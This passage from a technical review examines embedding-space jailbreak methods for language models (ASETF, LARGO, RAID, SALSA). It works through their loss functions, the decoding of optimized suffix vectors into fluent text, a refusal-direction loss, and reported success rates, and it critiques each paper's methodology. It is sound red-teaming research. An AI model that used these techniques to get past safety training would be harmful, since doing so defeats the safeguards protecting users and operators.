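where $\phi$ is the list of suffix vectors, $x$ the request, $y$ the wanted opening and $E$ the token embeddings of the target model. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of how far apart two collections of points are. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

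$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\lVert f \rVert \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}[f(Y)],$$

the largest difference in average value that any function $f$ from a certain class of smooth functions can find between them. If no such function can tell the two apart, the MMD is zero.

Nobody has to search for the best $f$, because the MMD can be estimated from similarities between pairs of points. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which ASETF's loss follows. For suffix vectors $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ and token embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_m$ it is

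$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne i'} k(\phi_i, \phi_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j \ne j'} k(e_j, e_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm} \sum_{i,j} k(\phi_i, e_j).$$

The similarity $k(a,b)$ is a Gaussian, $\exp(-\lVert a-b \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The sum over pairs of tokens is constant because the token embeddings are fixed. Lowering the MMD therefore means raising the average similarity between suffix vectors and tokens while keeping the suffix vectors from becoming too similar to each other.

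The vocabulary of two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the earlier examples shows both effects. With $\sigma = 1$ and a suffix of two vectors, the estimate works out as follows:

| Position of the two suffix vectors | Similarity to each other | Average similarity to the tokens | MMD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| both at (3, 3) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.36 |
| both at (0.6, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| one on each token | 0.37 | 0.68 | −0.63 |

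(The estimate can be negative because it leaves out each point's similarity to itself.) Gradient descent on this term would pull vectors back from (3, 3) and then spread them out.

The width $\sigma$, called the bandwidth, sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. If it is far too small, all similarities are practically zero and the gradient vanishes. A width that is far too large makes all embeddings look similar, so the term compares little more than the averages of the two collections. The usual rule, described in *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), is to set $\sigma$ to the median distance between the points. Wang and colleagues fix it at 1, which is probably the right order of magnitude. For a model with 4,096 coordinates per embedding and a spread of about 0.02 in each, roughly the figure in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues,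 two random tokens are about 1.8 apart.

By the same numbers, the MMD term constrains any single vector only weakly. A random vector with the same spread as the embeddings is also about 1.8 away from every token, so its average similarity to the vocabulary is nearly the same as a real token's. A vector that exactly matches a token adds one perfect match to an average over 32,000 tokens, which hardly changes the average. Real embeddings form clusters, so the contrast will be less extreme in practice, but the term mainly keeps the vectors at a plausible length and spread. The translator has to turn the vectors into tokens and make the text fluent, because the MMD term does not place vectors on tokens or depend on their order.

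### How the translator learns

The translator is GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters from 2021. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on English Wikipedia, with no harmful text and no adversarial suffixes. Each training example comes from two consecutive sentences:

1. GPT-J's own embedding table turns the first sentence into vectors. This sentence is the context.
2. The target model's embedding table turns the second sentence into vectors. In the free-vector version, random noise is added to them.
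3. A trainable linear layer converts the second list of vectors into GPT-J's format.
4. GPT-J reads both lists and learns to write out the second sentence.

If the context has embeddings $E_C$, the second sentence has target-model embeddings $E_S$, and its tokens are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the training loss for one pair is

$$J = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(s_i \mid E_C \oplus E_S W,\; s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}\big),$$

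where $W$ is the linear layer and $\oplus$ joins the two lists. For an attack, the harmful request takes the place of the first sentence and the optimized suffix takes the place of the second.

The linear layer is needed to convert one model's embedding coordinates into the other's. The paper introduces it as a way to match different embedding lengths, but the lengths already match here, since GPT-J and Llama 2 7B both have 4,096 coordinates per token.

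Without noise, the training task has an almost trivial solution: GPT-J could recover the second sentence by looking up which row of the embedding table each vector came from. A translator that had learned only this lookup would return a GCG suffix unchanged. GPT-J can also use what it has learned about English to predict words from their context. The lookup and the context always agree on Wikipedia sentences, so training doesn't determine which the translator should follow when they conflict, as they do on a garbled suffix. Adding noise favours fluent output because it makes the exact lookup unreliable, so the translator has to use the surrounding words to choose between candidates.

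In the GCG version, the translator evidently gained fluency at the expense of closeness to the original embeddings, since the average perplexity of the prompts for Llama 2 fell from 1,513 to 37. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary of the method, which describes fluent text "with almost no change in embedding". The translator's input already consists of real tokens, so it can change the text only by replacing some of them, and each replacement moves the embedding at that position by the full distance between two tokens. Free vectors lie between tokens, so translating them with almost no change is at least possible.

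For several target models, Wang and colleagues train one translator on all of them. The same second sentence goes through each target's embedding table in turn, and the loss is the average over the $M$ targets:

$$J_{\text{multi}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} J_j .$$

This training teaches GPT-J to produce the same text from every target model's embeddings. It doesn't favor text that works on all the targets, because it doesn't use their replies. Any ability to transfer has to come from the suffix, which the search optimizes on several models at once, or from the readable text itself.

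### Success, fluency and diversity

The GCG version reports attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, using requests from AdvBench and a new suffix for each request. It compares ASETF with GCG and three other methods. MasterKey fine-tunes a model to rewrite jailbreak templates that have worked before, GPTFuzzer randomly changes templates written by people, and GBRT optimizes prompts using Gumbel-Softmax and the gradients of a safety classifier.

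| Target | Method | Perplexity | Success by phrase matching | Success by GPT-3.5 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | GCG | 1,513 | 90% | 61% | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 | MasterKey | 44 | 90% | 42% | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 | GPTFuzzer | 62 | 81% | 45% | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 | GBRT | 1,815 | 72% | 39% | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | ASETF | 37 | 91% | 59% | 0.50 |
| Vicuna | GCG | 1,214 | 93% | 71% | 0.92 |
| Vicuna | MasterKey | 44 | 66% | 58% | 0.82 |
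| Vicuna | GPTFuzzer | 62 | 71% | 62% | 0.73 |
| Vicuna | GBRT | 1,584 | 83% | 51% | 0.43 |
| Vicuna | ASETF | 46 | 92% | 67% | 0.55 |

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences, up to four words long, each prompt shares with the others, so a lower value means more varied prompts. Self-BLEU and perplexity both cover the whole prompt, including the request, which lowers every method's perplexity because it is ordinary English.

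ASETF's gain in fluency is large and does not depend on any judge. Its success rate is about the same as GCG's, and its suffixes have the perplexity of a handwritten template. By the GPT-3.5 judge, its success rate is slightly below GCG's on both models, so the abstract's claim that ASETF does "much better" than existing techniques is true of success rate only when GCG is excluded.

The free-vector version extends the comparison to four open models. On Llama 2, ASETF's success rate rises to 74%, while GCG's remains at 61%. The baselines are unreliable, however. Published success rates for GCG on this model and these requests range from 23.7% to 88%, according to the collection in *Sockpuppetting* (2026), so ASETF's 13-point lead is much smaller than the variation in GCG's results between papers. ASETF's comparison also reports success rates of 63% to 67% on Llama 2 for AutoDAN, an attack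 meant to produce more readable jailbreaks, but *Don't Say No* (2024) left Llama out of its AutoDAN experiments because the attack seemed to fail there. The two studies ran different code and used different judges, and at least one of these results reflects those differences more than AutoDAN's effectiveness.

Wang and colleagues used a lenient test to judge ASETF's attacks. They gave GPT-3.5 the request and the reply, asked whether the text was harmful or offensive, and told it to count a reply as unsafe if any part was harmful. They didn't ask whether the reply fulfilled the request, so a violent story would count as a success even if the request had been for instructions.

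### How much of the suffix survives translation

Wang and colleagues never report how often the untranslated vectors succeed, so we can't tell how many successful attacks are lost in translation. A separate experiment gives an idea of how large the loss could be. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, optimized universal suffixes for Llama 2 7B both as free vectors and as tokens, with a penalty that pushed the latter towards valid tokens. The vectors succeeded on 100% of AdvBench requests and the tokens on 77.8%. If ASETF's vectors also succeeded on every request, a 74% success rate after translation would mean that translation lost about a quarter of the attacks.

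Instead of such a comparison, the paper gives a plot of the embeddings before and after translation, reduced to two dimensions with t-SNE, in which the two sets of points nearly coincide. This method preserves which points are neighbours but not how far apart they are. The earlier experiments on projection showed that an attack still works only if any shifts in the embeddings are small, and this kind of plot cannot show whether they were small enough.

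The GCG version comes closer to a before-and-after test, because GCG is both its first stage and a baseline. By the GPT-3.5 judge, the translated suffixes score two points lower than GCG's on Llama 2 and four points lower on Vicuna. Such a small drop is surprising, because GCG suffixes are fragile and the translator has replaced most of the tokens. The translation may preserve what made the suffixes work, or fluent text on the right topic may get past these models fairly often, whatever vectors it came from.

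The ablations, in which Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method, bear on this question:

| Variant | Llama 2: perplexity | Llama 2: success by GPT-3.5 | Vicuna: perplexity | Vicuna: success by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 37 | 59% | 46 | 73% |
| Translator trained without the context sentence | 75 | 49% | 66 | 56% |
| Target model's output layer instead of a translator | 83 | 28% | 86 | 39% |
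| Twenty handwritten jailbreak templates | 29 | 51% | 29 | 52% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that removing the context roughly doubled the perplexity on Llama 2. It also lowered the success rate by 10 points there and by 17 on Vicuna. This drop suggests that some of the success comes from text that continues the request naturally. If the translator helped only by reproducing the vectors faithfully, it should have done about as well without seeing the request, or better, since it would have had less reason to depart from them.

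The output-layer variant is a weak comparison because a model's output layer is designed to take activations from its last internal layer, and here it received input embeddings. Wang and colleagues give this mismatch as the likely reason for the poor results. Nothing in this variant selects for fluent text, so its prompts should have been about as garbled as GCG's, yet their perplexity on Llama 2 was 83, compared with 1,513 for GCG's. They do not explain the difference.

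The handwritten templates use no gradients, and by the same judge they did nearly as well as the full method on Llama 2. Wang and colleagues object that templates need human expertise, which is fair. But the result still matters as evidence about mechanism, because it means that roughly half of the requests can be made to "succeed" on this judge with text that is not derived from an optimized suffix.

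The free-vector version adds a control that appends random tokens. These are gibberish, so they differ from ASETF's suffixes in both origin and readability. A simple way to separate the two differences would be to give the translator random vectors, with the same request as context, and measure how often the resulting fluent text works. If it worked nearly as often as ASETF's suffixes, the optimization would add very little to the success rate. This is plausible because *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) generated natural prompts without any adversarial objective and found jailbreaks among them.

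A paraphrasing test in the free-vector version, in which the target receives a reworded prompt instead of the original, gives some indirect evidence. On Llama 2, ASETF's success rate fell from 74% to 37% and GCG's from 61% to 21%. ASETF kept half of its successes and GCG about a third, so the readable suffixes withstood paraphrasing better, though the losses in percentage points were nearly equal (37 and 40). If a readable suffix worked purely through its meaning, a good paraphrase should have preserved most of the effect, so exact wording apparently still mattered. GCG's 21% is also surprisingly high, since a string of broken tokens can hardly be reworded. Some of it, and therefore some of ASETF's 37%, may be the rate at which Llama 2 answered the reworded requests without help from a suffix.

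### Universal suffixes and other models

For the universal test, Wang and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests at once and translated it. They report that the success rate fell, and suggest this was because the translator had trained with only one context at a time. Their limitations section gives another possible reason, which is that a universal suffix has to carry more information, and a suffix of fixed length can carry only so much.

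In the GCG version, the tables show no such fall. Every figure for GCG and ASETF in the universal table is identical to the corresponding figure for suffixes made for a single request, down to the second decimal of the perplexity. Two separate experiments would not produce this, so one set of results must have been copied in place of the other. The universal results seem to have replaced the single-request ones, because GCG's Self-BLEU on Vicuna is 0.92, a value that is hard to explain unless all the prompts end in the same suffix. If so, the single-request table compares ASETF with a universal GCG suffix, which is a weaker baseline than a suffix made for that specific request.

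ASETF's success rate on Vicuna by the GPT-3.5 judge is also inconsistent. It is 67% in the main comparison and 73% in the ablation table, though the perplexity and the other two measures are the same in both. In the free-vector version, the Vicuna success rates listed before paraphrasing match those for universal suffixes and not those for single requests, so the paraphrasing test may have used different suffixes for different models. None of these discrepancies is large enough to overturn the result on fluency, but the success rates are too inconsistent to support conclusions from differences of a few points, such as ASETF's small deficit against GCG.

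For transfer to new models, the search used Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B v1.5 together, and Wang and colleagues tried the translated suffixes on three models outside the search:

| Model outside the search | Success by phrase matching | Success by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 79% | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 47% | 31% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 51% | 34% |

Vicuna 7B v1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the search covered only one family of models, and two of the three new targets are larger members of it. ChatGLM3 is the only test outside the family. It was no harder to attack than Llama 2 13B, which is mildly encouraging for the method, but the GCG version gives no success rate for the bare requests on ChatGLM3 and none for untranslated GCG suffixes on any of the three. The table therefore shows that some translated suffixes worked on other models, but not whether translation made them more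 or less likely to work.

The choice of models also helps the free-vector version. Llama 2 and Vicuna can share free vectors only because one was fine-tuned from the other. A search over Llama 2 and ChatGLM3 together would have needed a way to convert vectors between them.

Both abstracts also say that the suffixes can successfully attack commercial models, naming ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper supports this only with examples of individual exchanges in which a suffix worked on ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's older PaLM model or GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. It gives no success rate for any of them and no count of failed attempts. The examples show that an attack succeeded at least once on each of these systems, all long since replaced, but the success rate could have been one in two or one in two hundred.

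### When the readable text changes the question

Wang and colleagues use translation partly to understand why adversarial suffixes work. Their main example, used against the commercial models, is a request for a manual on escaping from prison. The translated suffix begins a quotation from someone's diary about wanting to escape. They think the diary supplies a fictional setting, so the model treats the request as part of a story and answers it.

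That plausibly explains why this text works, but not why the original vectors worked, because nothing shows that the vectors also stood for a diary or for fiction. The translator received the request as input and had been trained to continue sentences in the style of an encyclopedia. Those two facts alone make a quotation about escaping a likely output. Khashabi and colleagues had already found that the words nearest to an optimized prompt may be unrelated to its function, and a translator that rewards fluency has even more room to produce unrelated text.

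The other published examples are similar. The translator adds a suffix about students voting on whether a story is real to a request for a fake news story, the beginning of a tale about a group planning to rob a jeweller to a request about shoplifting, and a remark on how well a film treats the subject to a request about identity theft. Each addition gives the model something new to respond to. The model may then respond to the addition instead, and the reply may not be useful to someone who wanted the original request answered. In one of the listed successes, a request for a tutorial on insider trading, the first step in the reply is to use a reputable broker. GCG's gibberish can also disrupt a reply, but it seldom introduces a new subject. The risk that a suffix changes the question grows with readability, and the GPT-3.5 judge was poorly suited to detect such changes because it checked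 whether the reply was harmful, not whether it answered the request.

Wang and colleagues report as a limitation that, in the individual cases they inspected, attacks tended to fail when the translated text leaned towards the meaning of the request, and the text became incoherent when it leaned towards the original embeddings. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this trade-off and the weaker universal suffixes among the method's weaknesses. The failures seem to conflict with the ablation in which the context sentence raised the success rate. Perhaps a little relevance to the request helps but too much makes the model refuse again, though no experiment varied the amount.

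ASETF has no setting for the balance between fidelity and fluency either. The translator's loss has only one term, for recovering Wikipedia sentences, so training determines the balance. The loss doesn't include the target model's reply, and there is no further search after translation to repair what was lost. Akar later had a language model rewrite the suffix into fluent text halfway through a token search, then continued the search. On a harmless task, making models answer in German, this worked better than no rewriting, both on new prompts and on other models. *LARGO* (2025), another later method, has the target model put the optimized vectors into words instead of using a separate translator.

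## Decoding suffix embeddings with the target model itself or with a guided search

ASETF uses its translated suffixes without first testing whether they work. In *LARGO*, by Ran Li, Hao Wang and Chengzhi Mao, the target model itself decodes the optimized vectors into text, and the attack tests each text before accepting it. *RAID*, also from 2025, is closer to projection because it searches for tokens that lie near the vectors and also read well together.

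### LARGO's loop

LARGO starts with a row of zero vectors after the request and then repeats four steps:

1. Use gradient descent on the vectors to make the wanted opening more likely.
2. Insert the vectors into a new prompt to the same model and have it write out their content as text.
3. Append the text to the request, run the model, and check whether the reply contains an affirmative opening and no refusal phrase.
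4. If the check fails, look up the embeddings of the text and go back to step 1 with those as the starting vectors.

The second step borrows a method from interpretability research, where researchers had already fed a model's activations back into it to get a description in words. This step doesn't favour tokens near the vectors. The text has as many tokens as there were vectors, but no token corresponds to a particular vector.

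When Zhang and colleagues restarted their search from real tokens in a similar way, the loss jumped each time. LARGO can still succeed despite such jumps because it needs only one text that works. It works partly by generating texts and testing them, while the gradient keeps changing the embedding that the model has to describe.

### Success rates and a stricter judge

Li, Wang and Mao attacked Llama 2 and Phi-3, a Microsoft model with about four billion parameters. On AdvBench, with 200-token suffixes, LARGO succeeded on 42% of requests for Llama 2 7B, 51% for Llama 2 13B and 79% for Phi-3. The suffixes had perplexities of 65, 26 and 54, respectively.

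LARGO's average lead over AutoDAN is 27.3 points, and the 44-point lead reported in the abstract comes from one setting. On Llama 2 7B with AdvBench, the lead is 24 points. GCG came closer to LARGO on that model, with 39%. The percentages fit a test set of 200 requests, so LARGO beat GCG there by six requests, which could easily be chance.

On Llama 2 13B, GCG reached only 20%, 31 points below LARGO. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), a paper on a different attack, reports 40% for GCG on the 7B model, which agrees with LARGO's baseline, but 35% rather than 20% on the 13B. Different requests or judges could explain the difference on the 13B model, but GCG may also have run poorly on it in LARGO's experiments.

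The check in step 3 is a form of phrase matching, and the same kind of matching produced the success rates above. LARGO therefore keeps searching until it finds a reply that its own judge accepts. As a safeguard, Li, Wang and Mao rescored the Llama 2 7B results with StrongREJECT, which uses GPT-4 to assess whether a reply complies and whether its content is specific and convincing:

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Phrase matching | StrongREJECT |
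|---|---|---|
| LARGO | 42.0% | 28.0% |
| GCG | 39.0% | 25.5% |
| AutoDAN | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 2.0% | 2.0% |

AdvPrompter trains a model to write jailbreak suffixes. The ranking of the methods stays the same, but LARGO, GCG and AutoDAN each lose about a third of their successes. LARGO loses no more than GCG, which is a good result because a readable suffix has more scope to change the question.

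The Phi-3 results did not get this second check, and some of the published replies suggest it was needed. One suffix for Phi-3 is a fragment of structured data about scheduling a meeting. When asked for malware, the model wrote a program with "malware" in its name whose task is a scheduled meeting. Another suffix describes a guest arriving at an event, and in the reply to a request about insider trading, the guest gets secrets about upcoming films from his host. The 79% probably includes many replies like these.

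### Random vectors put into words

Li, Wang and Mao tested whether the text works because of the vectors or whether any fluent paragraph would work. They had each model turn random vectors into text and appended that text to the requests.

| Target | Success, random vectors | Success, optimized vectors | Perplexity, random | Perplexity, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0% | 42.0% | 179 | 65 |
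| Llama 2 13B | 2.5% | 51.0% | 254 | 26 |
| Phi-3 | 5.5% | 79.0% | 537 | 54 |

ASETF did not include this control. An arbitrary paragraph from the same decoder rarely gets past these models, far less often than LARGO's suffixes do, so the content of the suffixes matters. Li, Wang and Mao conclude that the optimization encodes adversarial patterns in the vectors and that the text reflects them.

However, the control seems to have had fewer tries than LARGO, which tests each text and produces another if it fails. The control is described only as drawing random vectors and interpreting them, with no mention of tests or restarts. If each random text had an independent 2% chance of success on Llama 2 7B, ten tries would succeed on 18% of requests and 27 tries on 42%. On Llama 2 13B and Phi-3, 28 tries would be enough to match the optimized vectors.

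Retries would help less than this in practice, because some requests fail with nearly any text and the tries would not be independent. I would be surprised if retries alone closed the whole gap, but they could close a substantial part of it.

The optimized texts are also more fluent than the others, as measured by perplexity, which Li, Wang and Mao take as a sign that the optimized vectors are more meaningful to the model. But after the first round, LARGO's vectors start from the embeddings of text the model has just written, which should favour fluent output regardless of what the gradient contributes.

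A stricter control would run the whole loop for the same number of rounds but replace each gradient step with a random shift of the same size. If LARGO still did much better, the difference would have to come from how the optimization changed the vectors. The current experiment shows that the full procedure finds better text than a single random draw, but not how much of the improvement comes from selection.

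### Longer suffixes and universal suffixes

LARGO depends heavily on length. On Llama 2 7B, its success rate rose as follows:

| Suffix length in tokens | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.0% | 69 |
| 100 | 19.5% | 41 |
| 200 | 42.0% | 65 |
| 300 | 65.0% | 22 |

Li, Wang and Mao attribute the rise to greater capacity for encoding adversarial patterns. A longer passage also gives the model more unrelated material to respond to, and phrase matching would count some of those responses as successes. Running the random-vector control at each length would help distinguish these explanations.

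Length affects GCG differently because GCG changes one token per step, while gradient descent changes every vector. GCG normally uses 20 tokens, and a 500-step run can change each of them 25 times on average. With 200 tokens, that average falls to 2.5. The shortlist of possible swaps also grows from 5,120 to 51,200, so a batch of 512 covers 1% of it instead of 10%.

Other experiments confirm that extra tokens can make a suffix worse. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) tested suffixes of several lengths on Gemma 7B, using random search with 1,000 iterations. Suffixes of 25 tokens worked best, and those of 60 had the lowest success rate. Longer suffixes can in principle do anything that shorter ones can, so the poor results suggest that good long suffixes are harder to find. Universal suffixes can also overfit. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses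 Before They Reach Users* (2025) attacked a defended Llama 3 8B with a version of GCG. Lengthening the suffix from 20 tokens to 25 lowered success on unseen examples to 64.1%, and lengthening it to 30 lowered success to 45.5%. That study concerned prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, but the overfitting problem is the same.

These results matter for LARGO's universal test. Li, Wang and Mao optimized one suffix on 10 requests and tested it on 200, giving GCG the same suffix length, batch size and number of epochs as LARGO, rather than its usual settings:

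| Target | LARGO success | GCG success | LARGO perplexity | GCG perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% | 9.5% | 19 | 1,094 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.5% | 5.5% | 11 | 1,101 |
| Phi-3 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 107 | 1,739 |

The equal settings suit LARGO but not GCG. With 20 tokens, 500 steps and 25 training requests, GCG's original universal suffix for Llama 2 7B worked on 84% of unseen requests. The judges and requests differ, but hardly enough to explain GCG's fall to 9.5% under the equal settings. Long GCG suffixes can work if the search runs longer. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), which tried to make defended models write the word "purple", used 200 tokens in one case, but with 3,000 steps and a handwritten starting string. LARGO's suffixes are more fluent, but its advantage in universal success is probably due to the settings.

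LARGO's own universal results may also overstate how well its suffixes work on new requests, because the test requests help choose the suffix. The published algorithm scores each round's text on those requests and returns the text with the highest score.

### Transfer between the tested models

Li, Wang and Mao also tested the suffixes that had succeeded on one model on the other models, adding Qwen2.5 14B as a fourth target. The suffix counts below are inferred from the percentages.

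| Source and method | Suffixes | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 78 | – | 5.1% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, LARGO | 84 | – | 13.1% | 19.0% | 13.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, GCG | 40 | 12.5% | – | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, LARGO | 102 | 31.4% | – | 23.5% | 8.8% |
| Phi-3, GCG | 109 | 0.9% | 0.9% | – | 2.8% |
| Phi-3, LARGO | 158 | 12.0% | 7.6% | – | 13.3% |

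LARGO did better in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, from Llama 2 13B to Qwen, GCG's 12.5% is only five suffixes out of 40, so that result is weak evidence.

In the random-vector control, which serves as a rough baseline, random text worked on 2.0% to 5.5% of requests for the Llama 2 models and Phi-3. LARGO's transferred suffixes beat that on all three. But the transfer test includes only requests where the attack had already worked on the source model, and these are likely to be easier on any model. Each method is also tested on its own set of such requests.

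Li, Wang and Mao say LARGO leads because it finds semantic weaknesses that many models share, while GCG finds token-level weaknesses. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that 200 tokens of unrelated prose distract different models about equally well.

### RAID's three loss terms

LARGO's optimization uses only the loss for the wanted opening. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, added two further terms in the hope of steering the vectors away from refusal and towards ordinary text:

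$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAID}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda_{\text{ref}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} + \lambda_{\text{MMD}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMD}}.$$

The first term is the familiar compliance term. The last is the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, with either token embeddings or the activations of harmless text as the reference. ASETF also uses this measure. Nguyen and colleagues call it a coherence term, although it ignores the order of the vectors, as it does in ASETF.

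The refusal term is the new part. Let $a$ be the model's activation in a middle layer at the last token of the suffix, and $d$ the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Removing the part of $a$ that lies along $d$ gives

$$p = a - (d \cdot a)\,d .$$

RAID also keeps a running average $r$ of the activations that precede actual refusals. To collect them, it turns the current vectors into several trial texts by choosing at random among each vector's nearest tokens, then records the activation whenever the model refuses. The loss is

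$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} = \max\{0,\; \lVert a-p\rVert - \lVert a-r\rVert + m\},$$

where the margin $m$ is a positive constant. It falls as $a$ moves towards the version of itself without refusal and away from the average refusal, and it is zero once $a$ is closer to $p$ than to $r$ by at least the margin.

For an example in two dimensions, let $d = (1, 0)$, $r = (5, 3)$ and $m = 1$:

| Activation $a$ | Part along $d$ | Distance to $p$ | Distance to $r$ | Loss |
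|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| (1, 4) | 1 | 1.00 | 4.12 | 0 |
| (3, 9) | 3 | 3.00 | 6.32 | 0 |

The method is meant to produce the move to (1, 4). The move to (3, 9) also brings the loss to zero, but it leaves the activation's component along the refusal direction unchanged. A term that penalized $d \cdot a$ directly would not allow this. A model with thousands of dimensions has many directions perpendicular to the refusal direction, so a low refusal loss doesn't guarantee that the refusal signal has shrunk.

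### A beam search from vectors to tokens

To get text, Nguyen and colleagues go through the suffix from left to right. At position $i$, with optimized vector $z_i$, they score each candidate token $v$ by

$$S(v) = \lambda \cos(z_i, e_v) + (1-\lambda)\log p(v \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

The cosine measures how closely the token's embedding $e_v$ points in the direction of the vector. The second part measures how naturally the token continues the request and the suffix so far, according to the target model. Only the 32 to 128 tokens with the highest cosines are candidates.

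A beam search keeps several partial suffixes, here 4 to 16. It extends each with every candidate token, adds up the scores and keeps the best few. This lets it accept a worse token at one position if better ones follow, which projecting each vector separately cannot do.

Closeness and fluency are hard to balance because they are measured on different scales. Suppose "lamp" has a cosine of 0.40 and a probability of 0.0001, and "the" has a cosine of 0.25 and a probability of 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "lamp" scores −4.41 and "the" scores −1.37, so "the" wins because it is more fluent. "Lamp" wins only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.976. Nguyen and colleagues do not give the value of $\lambda$ they used. Their pseudocode has a variant that takes less compute and uses the probability of short word sequences, apparently without the logarithm. With plain probabilities and equal weights, "lamp"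 would win.

The shortlist limits fluency further. It contains the 128 tokens nearest to a vector, or 0.4% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. If none of them fits the sentence, no weighting can produce a fluent suffix.

Judging by the published examples, this is a serious limitation. Nguyen and colleagues describe RAID's suffixes as natural and low in perplexity, but they report no perplexity figures. The suffixes they print each consist of a few fragments, and some mix alphabets. They look more like GCG's output than English.

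### RAID against ASETF and GCG

On AdvBench, without a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's text), RAID had the highest success rate or tied for it on all four models:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Guanaco 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 18% | 16% | 52% | 48% |
| GCG | 88% | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |
| COLD-Attack | 88.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
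| ASETF | 91% | 95% | – | 94% |
| RAID | 92.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RAID leads ASETF by 1.35 points on Llama 2, but the two results come from different experiments. Nguyen and colleagues copied ASETF's phrase-matching results from its paper because the code was unavailable. Wang and colleagues had also reported success rates of 74%, 80% and 82% for the same three models, as judged by GPT-3.5. RAID's table gives GCG's success rate on Llama 2 as 88%, while its text gives 80%. This 8-point discrepancy is much larger than RAID's lead over ASETF.

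Nguyen and colleagues do not say who or what judged the replies, but the high scores suggest phrase matching. One of RAID's printed successes answers a request about counterfeit goods by telling the reader to sell only authentic products. The original paper on COLD-Attack, which searches for fluent attacks under constraints, is *COLD-Attack* (2024). It reports 92% success on Llama 2 by phrase matching and 66% by a GPT judge, with a perplexity of 25.

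A control with random tokens would also have helped, because some of RAID's short fragments may work for the same reason random tokens do. When Wang and colleagues appended random tokens to requests for Llama 2, phrase matching counted 27% as successes and their GPT-3.5 judge counted 13%.

Nguyen and colleagues report no ablations for RAID either. They credit the refusal term for much of its performance, but they never run the method without that term, without the MMD term, or with nearest-token projection instead of beam search. It is therefore unclear which of these three components, if any, is responsible for RAID's results.

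The test with system prompts on Llama 2 is even weaker. With a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest, RAID's success rate fell from 92% to 60%, against 50% for COLD-Attack and 20% for GCG. With a longer prompt that included an instruction to answer safely, RAID and COLD-Attack tied at 20% and GCG scored zero. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless report a clear margin in both cases. All the rates are multiples of ten, so the test may have used ten requests. If so, RAID led COLD-Attack by a single request with the short prompt. RAID's drop from 92% is large enough to take more seriously, and it suggests that its suffixes are fragile.

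### The vector, the meaning or the effect

RAID's decoder stays closest to the suffix vectors. At each position, it picks a token by its direction in the embedding space, and departs from the closest match only to make the text more fluent. ASETF's translator also takes each vector as input, but its output can move further from the vectors so that the text continues the request. LARGO doesn't keep its text close to the vectors at all, and at best the text preserves what they mean to the model.

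None of these properties guarantees that the attack still works after decoding. Khashabi and colleagues showed experimentally that the words nearest to a vector can be misleading. They also note that optimizing from different starting points gives different vectors for the same task. A set of vectors may therefore not correspond to any single text, so a decoder can represent the vectors accurately and still produce text that doesn't have their effect on the model.

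The vectors from Prompt Embedding Optimization project exactly to the original request, so a search that rewards closeness would tend to return that request and lose the attack. Describing the vectors in words might also fail, because Li and colleagues observe that the model still interprets the altered vectors as the original request.

Only LARGO guards against this, by running each text on the target and rejecting those that fail. This check probably matters more to LARGO's success than the faithfulness of its descriptions. RAID also runs trial texts during the search, but it uses them to update its average refusal, and its final beam search doesn't account for whether the text works.

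*SALSA* (2026) takes the emphasis on effect further and doesn't decode a new set of optimized vectors for each request. It trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks, on suffixes that have already succeeded. The encoder maps a suffix $s$ to a region of a compact space, and the decoder learns to write the suffix out again from a point $z$ in that region. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s)}\big[\log p(s \mid z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big),$$

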